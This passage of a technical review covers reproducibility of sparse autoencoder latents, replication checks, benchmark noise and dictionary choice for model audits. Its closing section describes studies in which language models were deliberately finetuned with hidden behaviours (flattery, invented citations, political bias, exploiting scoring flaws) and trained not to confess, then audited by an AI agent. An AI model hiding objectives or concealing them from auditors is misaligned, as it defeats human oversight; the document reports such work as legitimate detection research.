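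The share of latents that reappear also varies with the model, layer and dictionary width, so a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. In TopK dictionaries of width 16,384, 22% of the latents were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2, compared with 3% at layer 10. For Gemma 2 2B, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% to 4.2% across three layers. Widening the Gemma dictionaries to 65,536 latents lowered the stable share at all three layers, in one case from 68% to 51%. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the same increase in width raised the unstable share from 6% to 47%.

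### The latents that do not reappear

Unstable latents activate less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44%. Many respond to how a word is spelled, such as whether it begins with "wr" or "Tro". Stable latents more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related words, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones. Given 100 labelled descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted another 100 into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy.

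Paulo and Belrose also found that latents with counterparts in many runs had better descriptions on average. But each run still misses some interpretable latents that another run finds. For example, one latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the second dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words.

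As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Very few latents were stable, but descriptions of them could still score highly, so it is useful to check both stability and description scores.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much the unstable latents matter by removing random sets of latents from the reconstruction. The unstable sets had four times as many latents as the stable sets and, given the average frequencies, should have had about 1.6 times as many activations. Removing the unstable sets still reduced variance explained only slightly and had a modest effect on GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable sets did much more damage. Rarity therefore doesn't fully explain the unstable latents' small effect. However, these results are averages over random sets on general text, so a few unstable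 latents could still be important for a particular subject.

Some of these latents may be different descriptions of the same part of the activations. Suppose a model represents several related concepts in a two-dimensional plane of activation space. Three latents pointing 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point in the plane, using at most two of them at a time. If another run learns the same three latents rotated by 60 degrees, each has a similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart. By the 0.7 test, the runs share none of these latents, even though both sets can reconstruct the whole plane.

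Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial activations in 32 dimensions. They used 80 concepts with unrestricted directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Even so, the latents learned for those 20 occupied more similar subspaces across runs than chance would produce.

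In the real GPT-2 dictionaries, the main directions that the unstable latents occupied in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. Some overlap is expected because the shared region is large. Its effective dimension is about 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable latents, and even a random 500-dimensional subspace would contain about 65% of the squared length of a typical direction. Gerasimov and colleagues say their experiments demonstrate a possible mechanism but don't prove that it explains every unstable latent.

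If a claim depends only on whether the dictionary can represent certain information, a second group that retrains the dictionary may be able to confirm it even with different latents. To confirm a claim about one numbered latent, the group needs to find a counterpart to that latent in the new dictionary.

### Training on fewer tokens

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh and colleagues trained four SAE designs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M, using text from FineWeb. They kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from a 500-million-token run, for budgets of 5, 25 or 50 million tokens.

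Reconstruction with 5 million training tokens was already close to that of the 500-million-token reference. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B used four configurations of BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token. Loss recovered was 97.9 to 98.7% with 5 million tokens, compared with 98.7 to 99.2% with 500 million. More data did not consistently improve the scores of the latents' descriptions.

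The latents themselves changed much more. Ghosh and colleagues matched ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries to the corresponding 500-million-token dictionaries, using the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives the share of latents that passed:

| Model | SAE design | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
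| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Dictionaries with low percentages can still be related. In the Gemma BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, although the average decoder similarity was only 0.45. When similarities are around this level, the share of latents that pass depends heavily on the threshold. For Qwen3-8B with BatchTopK and 50 million tokens, 73% of latents passed at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

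Paired latents with low similarity can have quite different meanings. One latent in a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner in the reference dictionary responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair with high similarity, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

Ghosh and colleagues don't mention seeds or starting weights when describing their training setup, but the runs probably started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs they list, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other). This would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. The reported match rates may therefore be higher than those a second group would get with its own seed.

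The matching results also don't include a comparison of two 500-million-token dictionaries trained with different seeds, which would estimate the highest match rate to expect. If two such dictionaries shared only 35% of their latents, a match rate of 28.9% would be close to the maximum. If they shared 90%, most of the missing matches would be due to the smaller budget.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from shorter training. Ghosh and colleagues state that all budgets had the same number of optimisation steps, but also that each selected activation was used only once. Both can't be true with their fixed batch size of 2,048. If each activation was used once, the smallest run made about 2,400 weight updates and the reference about 244,000. The smallest run would then have ended before the sparsity penalty was fully introduced, which takes 5,000 steps. In that case, a team with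 a small corpus might get more reproducible latents by training on it repeatedly. Koriagin and colleagues showed that repetition can work as measured by variance explained, but they did not match latents.

Two other experiments support the general trend without this ambiguity about seeds. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds after longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 dictionaries with different seeds at each of several training budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early, then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. More data therefore helps, but the remaining instability has another cause.

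Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the activations ends up with the same latents as one trained on all of them if two conditions hold. Training must reach the best possible solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to a failure of the first condition, since the loss has many local optima where training can end. The second condition fails for the rotated latents in the plane.

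### Making retraining more consistent

One remedy is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add the squared weights of the encoder and decoder to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda_w\left(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert_2^2\right)$$

In their language-model experiments, every decoder direction had length 1, so the decoder term was constant and the penalty affected only the encoder. They trained TopK dictionaries on one layer of Pythia-70M with three seeds. Among latents still in use, the penalty raised the share that passed the strict test from less than 2% to about 35%.

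However, regularisation left most latents unusable. At the sparsest setting, with 40 active latents per token, the ordinary dictionary had 16,384 usable latents and the regularised one had 1,699. If 2% of the ordinary dictionary's latents and 35% of the regularised one's were shared, that is about 330 and 600 latents, so the number of shared latents may have less than doubled. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size. Training an ordinary dictionary with about 1,700 latents would test this, but they did not do so.

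They also report that steering with a latent succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. This comparison excludes latents without a valid description, which were 115 of the 300 sampled from the regularised dictionary and none of the 300 from the ordinary one. Counting them as failures would lower the regularised dictionary's success rate to 8.0%.

Gerasimov and colleagues combine several training runs without changing the training loss. They pool the decoder directions from all the runs and discard any that have a similarity of at least 0.7 with one already in the pool. They then estimate how often each remaining direction reappears, build a new dictionary from the 16,384 most reproducible ones, and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

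The new dictionary had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. Its descriptions scored slightly higher (0.850 versus 0.818), and its individual latents identified known concepts about as well. It did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing latents changes only the intended concept. A modest number of source dictionaries was enough for stable latents to dominate.

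The brief training made some of the selected latents less reproducible again, which suggests that the less stable directions help reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. This made the dictionaries more stable but substantially worsened reconstruction.

Either method could remove a latent that a team trained its domain dictionary to capture, such as one for a rare disease. A weight penalty tends to remove latents that contribute little to reconstruction, and pooling removes those that few runs find. Neither study tested specialist concepts, so a team should check the concepts it cares about before and after applying the method.

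### What this means for each kind of dictionary

Narrow dictionaries are often trained on numbers of tokens in the range where Ghosh and colleagues found low match rates. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, used 49 million tokens. If match rates for medical text were similar to those for web text, retraining with a different seed could well fail to reproduce half or more of the latents. This is an inference, because the language-model studies that name their training data used general text. The medical dictionaries also use JumpReLU, for which Ghosh and colleagues give no match rates.

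Concept frequency complicates the comparison. Unstable latents activate less often than stable ones on average, and specialist concepts are rare in broad text, so a general dictionary's latents for these concepts may be among its less reproducible ones. This is also an inference, and a fairly weak one, because most of the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues describe respond to spelling rather than specialist subjects.

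Training on domain text makes specialist concepts more common, which could make their latents more stable. In the earlier toy case, medical symptoms appeared on 0.2% of tokens in broad text and 15% in medical text. A dictionary trained on 4 billion broad tokens would see about 8 million examples, and one trained on 49 million medical tokens would see about 7.4 million, which would count for much more in its loss. If a concept also appeared on 0.2% of broad tokens but was only ten times as common in medical text, the medical dictionary would see about 1 million examples. When retrained, a small narrow dictionary might therefore reproduce the domain's most common concepts well but its rarer ones poorly.

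A team can test whether latents reappear by training a few more copies of the dictionary with different seeds, which takes little compute if the dictionary is small. Suppose it trains three extra copies and keeps only the latents that reappear in all of them. A latent with a 95% chance of reappearing in each copy has an 86% chance of being kept, one with a 50% chance has a 12.5% chance, and one with a 5% chance is almost never kept. The latents that are kept may still not be useful. All the copies are trained on the same text, so latents for the layout of exam questions could be just as reproducible as latents for diseases.

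Retraining with different seeds also provides a baseline for claims that a narrow dictionary contains new concepts. Suppose 60% of a medical dictionary's latents have no counterpart in Gemma Scope. If 55% of its latents also have no counterpart in a second medical dictionary trained with a different seed, the 60% figure is little evidence that medical text produced new concepts. Latents that reappear across the medical runs but have no counterpart in Gemma Scope are much better candidates for new concepts.

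Paulo and Belrose report, from personal communication with Google DeepMind's interpretability team, that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed. The release alone therefore can't be used to check whether a different seed would produce the same latents. The shared seed can also make dictionaries for neighbouring layers look more alike than they would if trained from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this probably affected one study that matched Gemma Scope latents between layers.

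The best indirect evidence on whether Gemma Scope's latents would reappear after retraining comes from the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues. In those dictionaries, 48 to 68% of latents were stable and at most 4% were unstable. They were trained with TopK on a billion tokens, whereas Gemma Scope used JumpReLU and at least 4 billion tokens. Both differences would probably make Gemma Scope's latents more stable. A typical Gemma Scope latent is therefore likely to have a counterpart in a new run, but a researcher whose argument depends on one latent should still check that latent.

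Training a new dictionary at the same site with a different seed is one way to check whether a latent depends on the original seed. A close counterpart in the new dictionary is good evidence that it doesn't. If the new dictionary was trained on only 50 million tokens, a missing counterpart is weak evidence of seed dependence, because dictionaries trained on so few tokens miss many latents that longer training finds.

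Gemma Scope 2 includes copies trained with different seeds, so a user can do part of this check without any training. They can take a latent from the main dictionary, find its nearest neighbour in each copy, and compare the texts on which the two latents are active. The results may not carry over to the wider dictionaries, because the copies cover only one combination of width and L0, and greater width lowered reproducibility in several of the experiments above.

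Adapted dictionaries need a different baseline because they start from a release's weights rather than random ones. Two teams that finetune the same released dictionary on medical text will probably end up with many matching latents, even if they use different documents. Much of that agreement would come from the shared starting weights. To find out whether a latent would appear without them, at least one team would have to start from a dictionary trained with another seed.

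## Comparing and checking findings between research groups

A second research group can check a claim about a latent by rerunning the analysis on the same dictionary file, repeating it with another dictionary, or testing the claim without any dictionary. Each check exposes different mistakes. A general-purpose release makes rerunning easy, but it also makes many groups depend on the same file.

### One claim and three checks

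Suppose a group uses a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents that covers the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The group reports that latent 9,140 represents drug dosages, and that the model gets worse at completing prescriptions when they set this latent to zero.

A second group downloads the same file and runs it on text the first group never used. It finds the latent active on 90% of dosages, but also on recipe quantities and paint mixtures, so "quantities with units" would be a better label. Rerunning can also expose a bug, hand-picked examples or an effect that depends on a few prompts. It can't show whether the latent exists only because of the starting weights, because everyone who loads the file gets the same latent.

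If one group reports a single latent for dosages, a second group can check whether the finding depends on one training run by looking for a counterpart in a dictionary trained with another seed. If the counterpart is active on the same text and has the same effect on prescriptions, the finding doesn't depend on that run. The second group might also try a wider dictionary and find one latent for tablets in milligrams and another for injections in millilitres. Setting either to zero would cause only part of the original effect. The model would still represent dosages, but the claim that they have a single latent would be wrong. Two dictionaries can still share a weakness, especially if they were trained on the same text with the same loss.

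For the check without a dictionary, the group compares labelled sentences with and without dosages to find a dosage direction, as Kissane and colleagues did for refusal. It then removes this direction from the model's activations and tests the model on the prescriptions again. If the model does worse, and removing a random direction does no harm, the claim about the model has support that doesn't depend on any SAE. If the model does just as well, the original effect may have come from something other than dosages. This check doesn't establish that latent 9,140 is a good detector of dosages, and the group must already know which concept to test.

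### What a shared release makes possible

When a dictionary is released, research groups can refer to its latents by the same numbers, and others can build tools around it. Lieberum and colleagues published the Gemma Scope weights under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them with attribution. Neuronpedia adds a public page for each latent, with text on which it is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites one of these pages as evidence. The page is for latent 78,155, which responds to tokens that follow punctuation and comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Readers can look at the page without writing any code, whereas for an unpublished task-specific dictionary they have only the examples in the paper.

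SAELens, an open-source library, gives researchers common code for loading dictionaries. This matters because releases differ in how they scale activations and set thresholds, and a mistake in either can look like a failed replication. Google DeepMind tags Gemma Scope 2 with the library's name on Hugging Face.

SAEBench provides a set of tests and a collection of dictionaries with different designs for the same model and layer. Hoang and colleagues ran the same analysis on three of these dictionaries, each with 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed one latent at a time in many contexts and measured how the model's output scores changed. With all three dictionaries, few latents changed the output in a consistent direction. But the number of latents that the benchmark linked to a city's country ranged from 2,828 with TopK to 12,900 with an ordinary ReLU design. A claim about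 how many latents store this fact would therefore depend on the dictionary used.

Scores on shared tests also vary by chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench tests five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the tests' random seed. The last column gives 3.93 times the standard deviation, the smallest difference between two single scores that would be reliable at the 95% level.

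| Test | What it measures | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | Whether five latents can classify text, over 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | Whether descriptions predict activations | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Whether one latent can classify text, over five datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | Whether removing latents reduces a classifier's bias | 0.174 | 0.031 |
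| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Whether removing latents harms only the intended classifier | 0.094 | 0.083 |

If one paper reports 0.09 on targeted probe perturbation and another reports 0.15, the gap does not show that their dictionaries differ. Chanin advises against using this test or spurious correlation removal, partly because some scores fell as the dictionaries trained for longer. Dictionaries with close scores are hard to rank on other tests too. Chanin trained four similar designs with three seeds each, and on several tests a different design scored highest with each seed.

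SAEBench includes tests of general attributes such as language and profession. A medical dictionary could score badly on these and still do what its developers wanted, so a low score would be weak evidence against its value for medical text.

### Agreement on one file is not independent evidence

If ten groups study the same latent in the same released dictionary and see the same pattern, their agreement confirms what the dictionary contains, but it is not ten independent confirmations that the pattern comes from the language model.

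Suppose there is an 80% chance that the latent is stable and would reappear in 95% of new training runs, and a 20% chance that it is unstable and would reappear in 5%. A rerun on the same file succeeds in both cases, so after ten reruns the chance that the latent is stable is still 80%. Finding a counterpart in one dictionary with a new seed raises it to about 99%:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05} = 0.987$$

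If the new dictionary has no counterpart, the chance falls to 17%.

Several research groups can agree on a convincing label for a latent even if training contributed little to that latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares descriptions of latents from ordinary dictionaries with descriptions of latents from dictionaries whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near its random starting values. The two sets of descriptions predicted activations almost equally well.

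Research groups may also share a misleading method for choosing latents. A common method ranks latents by how much the language model's loss rises when each one is set to zero. Delisle and Tan trained TopK dictionaries for ten models with several seeds and checked whether the 50 highest-ranked latents reappeared. In five of the models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

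They trace this to the direction that carries most of the variance in these models. A TopK dictionary can reconstruct that direction with one latent, or with several that point partly along it and whose remaining components cancel out. Different seeds lead to different combinations. Setting one of these latents to zero upsets the cancellation and raises the loss, so a large increase in loss doesn't mean that the latent represents an important concept.

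The Gemma 2 models did not have this problem, since 87% of the top latents reappeared for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model, compared with 56% for Llama 3.1 8B. Users of an existing dictionary can reduce the problem without retraining by excluding every latent whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This removed at most 4% of the latents in use, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 reappeared.

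### How excluded tokens change a fidelity score

Outside checks of releases mostly assess their overall quality, and published reversals of a claim about one numbered latent seem to be rare. Research groups have also disagreed about steering. Hoang and colleagues recount that Wu and colleagues found SAE latents unreliable for steering and often worse than simpler methods, while Arad and colleagues found that the result depends on the type of latent. Some latents mainly detect patterns in the input, and others have an understandable effect on the output. A rerun with the original latents would not have revealed that the choice of latents mattered.

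Delisle and Tan's recalculation of reconstruction scores is the clearest check of released dictionaries. In one test, a released dictionary for Pythia-160M explained 97.6% of the variance on text split into pieces of 128 tokens, but 87.8% on pieces of 2,049 tokens with the separators between documents left out. Splitting text into shorter pieces produces more first tokens, which often have enormous activations. Outside the dominant direction, the dictionary explained 80.6% of the variance on the short pieces and 82.2% on the long ones.

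The same exclusion rule doesn't work for every model. Leaving out the first token lowers the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma 2 2B, it lowers the share from 77% to 67%, and also leaving out the other special tokens, such as start-of-text markers, lowers it to 15%.

The next table shows some of the recalculated scores for the large releases, all on Wikipedia text.

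| Dictionary | L0 | Tokens left out | Variance explained | Variance explained outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, 16K | 82 | Start, end and padding | 79.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B, layer 21, 16K | 127 | Start, end and padding | 81.9% | 71.8% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B, layer 13, 16K | 61 | Start, end and padding | 87.6% | 72.7% |
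| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16, 32K | 32 | Start, end and padding | 62.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3 8B, layer 7, 65K | 50 | None | −2.1% | Far below zero |
| Same dictionary | 50 | 0.8% with extreme activations | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3 8B, layer 18, 65K | 50 | None | 77.5% | Far below zero |
| Same dictionary | 50 | 0.8% with extreme activations | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3 8B, layer 30, 65K | 50 | None | 92.6% | 70.5% |
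| Same dictionary | 50 | 0.8% with extreme activations | 71.6% | 69.2% |

A negative score means that the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average activation. Leaving out fewer than one token in 100 raises Qwen-Scope's score by 78 percentage points at layer 7 and lowers it by 21 points at layer 30. Since the Qwen Team also filtered its training data, the unfiltered scores include activations that the dictionaries were not trained on. The exact cutoff also matters. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median activation length removes no tokens, while a cutoff of 10 times removes 0.8%.

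The Gemma Scope 2 dictionary in the table scores 8 points higher than the Gemma 2 2B dictionary on overall variance explained, but slightly lower on variance explained outside the dominant direction. Neither column is a fair ranking, because the dictionaries have different L0 values and belong to different models. Still, a reader who saw only the overall figures could infer an advantage that the figures outside the dominant direction don't support.

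Releases don't even use the same formula. Lieberum and colleagues use the definition given earlier. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activations, without subtracting the mean:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}$$

If the mean accounts for half of the average squared length, a dictionary that explains 70% of the variance under the first formula scores 85% under the second. Delisle and Tan used the same formula for the Llama Scope and Gemma Scope rows in the table, so this difference doesn't affect those rows.

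### Changing only the dictionary

When a release includes dictionaries of several widths, a group can test whether a result depends on the dictionary without training its own. Duan (2026) did this with the 32K and 128K versions of Llama Scope in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. Duan studied whether the side effects of steering a latent are predictable from statistics computed before steering, such as how close the latent's direction is to those of other latents.

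Duan steered with each of 300 latents from each dictionary at layer 16 by adding the latent's direction to the activation at the last token. Consistency is the average similarity, ignoring sign, between the change in the output scores in each context and the average change across contexts. The side-effect score is the number of latents at layer 20 whose activation changed by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the output.

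Duan then tested the method as a practical filter by ranking latents that were not in the prediction model's training data and comparing 25 predicted to steer cleanly with 25 predicted to steer badly. Duan used the same model, layers, text, number of latents and steering strength for both widths.

| Result | 32K dictionaries | 128K dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in rank correlation over predicting from frequency alone | 0.451 | 0.420 |
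| Gain over predicting from activation strength alone | 0.386 | 0.266 |
| Side effects, expected clean against expected bad | 0.209 against 0.281 (p = 0.0001) | 0.248 against 0.293 (p = 0.088) |
| Consistency, expected clean against expected bad | 0.220 against 0.212 (p = 0.28) | 0.260 against 0.222 (p = 0.081) |

The side effects were predictable at both widths, but the filter clearly reduced them only at 32K. A filter based only on each latent's direct effect on the output scores significantly improved consistency at 128K (p = 0.012) but not at 32K (p = 0.068). A paper based on one width could easily have reported its result as a general property of steering in Llama 3.1 8B.

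However, the results don't prove that the filter's benefit depends on width. Both dictionaries gave lower side effects for the latents expected to be clean, and the groups were small. The same underlying effect can produce one p-value below 0.05 and another above it. A better test would directly compare the two reductions, 0.072 and 0.046.

Duan changed the layer 20 dictionary as well as the one at layer 16. The side-effect score counts latents at layer 20, so the wider dictionary may have changed both the measurement and the steering. Using the same layer 20 dictionary for both tests would separate these effects. A group checking latent 9,140 could measure the outcome by the model's accuracy on prescriptions, which requires no dictionary. It could then change the dictionary's width, seed and training text one at a time.

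### What a second group can rebuild

A research group can easily load a released dictionary but may be unable to rebuild it. Google, for example, trained Gemma Scope on proprietary text. Even with that text, an outside group would struggle to repeat the training runs exactly because, as Lieberum and colleagues note, jobs running at different speeds did not always receive the same data in the same order.

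Llama Scope's training text comes from SlimPajama, which is public. The paper describes the sampling method, which kept the proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources, and cut each document to 1,024 tokens. It doesn't give the number of training tokens, so a second group would have to guess how long to train. O'Neill and colleagues published the dataset for their medical dictionaries and reported the number of training tokens, so in this respect their narrow dictionaries are easier to rebuild than either large release.

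Public training text also helps explain why a latent is missing. If a Llama Scope dictionary has no latent for a rare disease, a researcher can count how often the disease appears in SlimPajama. If it appears thousands of times, competition for a limited number of latents is a more likely explanation than lack of text. Outsiders can't do this check for Gemma Scope because its training text isn't public.

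### The case for reporting consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report how consistent a dictionary is across training runs, along with its reconstruction error and sparsity. They say consistency makes findings easier for other groups to reproduce, allows labels to carry over between dictionaries, and gives outsiders more reason to trust a dictionary trained on private text. Outsiders can't inspect that text, but they can at least ask whether several runs on it found the same latents.

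Their measure is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching. For two dictionaries with $M$ latents each, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\cos\left(d_i,\ d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

Here $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. In the earlier example with French, German and numerals, the best pairing had a total similarity of 2.27, so the score is 0.76. Unlike the share of matched latents, this measure doesn't need a threshold.

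Song and colleagues trained several SAE designs on one layer of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. For TopK, the average similarity between paired latents was about 0.80 over three runs. It was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. The researchers also had a language model rate the similarity of paired latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 1.7 for the least similar pairs and 8.3 for the most similar, so the measure tracks meaning to some extent.

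The 0.80 figure is somewhat optimistic because Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each design its highest consistency. Their ranking also conflicts with the results of Paulo and Belrose and of Gerasimov and colleagues, who found an L1 penalty more reproducible than TopK. This may be because the L1 dictionary in the 2025 study had many rarely active latents, which lowered its average.

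Song and colleagues cite a theorem under which two dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents, but it requires perfect reconstruction, which real dictionaries don't achieve. In their experiments with artificial data, when a dictionary had 160 latents for 80 true concepts, each run recovered the concepts with a score of 0.95, but the runs agreed with each other at only 0.77. Low consistency between two dictionaries is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that either is wrong.

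Song and colleagues also respond to the view that latents are only a useful decomposition and need not be unique, arguing that a decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. They accept that exploratory work can rely on a single run, but want claims about causes or safety to meet a measured standard. Some researchers would rather study circuits, the larger computations that latents form together. Song and colleagues reply that circuits are hard to validate if their parts change between runs. They also doubt that the field will become more consistent without a deliberate effort to measure consistency.

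Later studies qualify the proposal more than they oppose it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, also recommends reporting stability across seeds together with reconstruction loss. But Delisle and Tan's results suggest that one average per dictionary isn't enough. When they removed the dominant direction before training, the share of top-ranked latents that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models, while the share for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%. An average over all latents would have missed most of the improvement. A paper about particular latents should therefore report how well those latents reappear.

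### What a narrow-dictionary paper needs to publish

For a narrow dictionary, the original paper has to supply what a release and its shared tools would otherwise provide. To make its findings checkable, the team should publish:

- the dictionary weights, with the exact model version, layer, site and activation scale, and code that loads them
- the number of every latent discussed, how the team chose it, and the texts on which it is active, including those that don't fit its label
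- the training text, or the steps for rebuilding it, and the same training details as for an adapted dictionary
- a separate test set, with the formula for variance explained, the length of the text pieces and the rule for excluding tokens
- at least one more dictionary with a different seed, and the similarity of each important latent to its closest counterpart
- the labelled examples and prompts that another group would need to test the claim without a dictionary

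If privacy rules prevent a hospital from publishing its notes, it may still be able to release the other dictionaries and a test set of public medical text. The weights also need a privacy review because they are learned from patients' data.

Some teams already report whether their dictionaries reproduce across random seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a dictionary with only 15 latents, which represent types of reasoning step. The researchers retrained it five times with different seeds and compared every pair of runs. On average, 93.3% of the latents matched at a similarity above 0.7. Such a small dictionary is probably much easier to reproduce than one with thousands of latents.

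## Choosing a dictionary for an audit

An auditor has to find a model's fault before knowing which concept to test, whereas a research group checking a published finding already knows the concept. The audited model is often one that a company has finetuned from a public model, and the auditor may have no dictionary release to start from. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) could evaluate only Gemma 2 in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* because few high-quality dictionaries for instruction-tuned models were public. Gemma Scope 2 has since provided such dictionaries for Gemma 3. Outsiders can't train a dictionary at all for a model whose weights are secret.

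### What each kind of dictionary can find

For a dictionary to reveal a fault, it must have a latent that responds to the fault, the audit's text must activate that latent, and the auditor must notice it among thousands of others. The chance of success is the product of the three:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{latent exists}) \times P(\text{active} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{active})$$

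Suppose the three probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 for a general release, which gives a 6% chance of finding the fault. A narrow dictionary trained on the right domain might have 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, which gives a 43% chance. But the auditor has to guess the domain in advance, and the narrow dictionary is the better choice only if that guess has at least a 14% chance of being right (6 divided by 43).

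These numbers are invented, but they show how much the choice depends on having a lead. An auditor who has read complaints about a chatbot's advice on painkillers probably has a much better than 14% chance of picking the right domain. An auditor with no lead and 50 plausible domains has a 2% chance with a single narrow dictionary and should search the release. Training ten narrow dictionaries would raise that chance to 20%, but the auditor would have to inspect ten sets of latents.

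An adapted dictionary falls between a task-specific dictionary and a shared general-purpose one. For an auditor who wants to keep the open search intact, adding latents to the frozen release is better than finetuning all its weights.

### Searching 56 models with hidden behaviours

The best evidence on real audits comes from models in which researchers have hidden a fault. Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. The same people can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, and a team's success doesn't show which of its tools mattered.

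*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that the same audit could be run many times with different tools. The researchers finetuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, using a milder method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

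The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under audit and had at most one extra tool in each setup. After generating 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

For the SAE tool, Sheshadri and colleagues used Goodfire's dictionary for layer 50 of the original Llama model and Goodfire's labels for it. They ran each model on 50 generic prompts and collected the 50 most active latents at every token. Another language model removed latents for syntax and discarded tokens whose remaining latents had no common theme, and the agent received the rest.

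The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The SAE tool provided little benefit on any type of model. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran the audited model on all of them and returned the results, without looking at the model's internals. The most successful version, which had the audited model continue raw text with no chat format, reached 58.0%.

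The dictionary helped most clearly with a model that argues against AI regulation when someone discusses specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. With two of the prompt-writing tools, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

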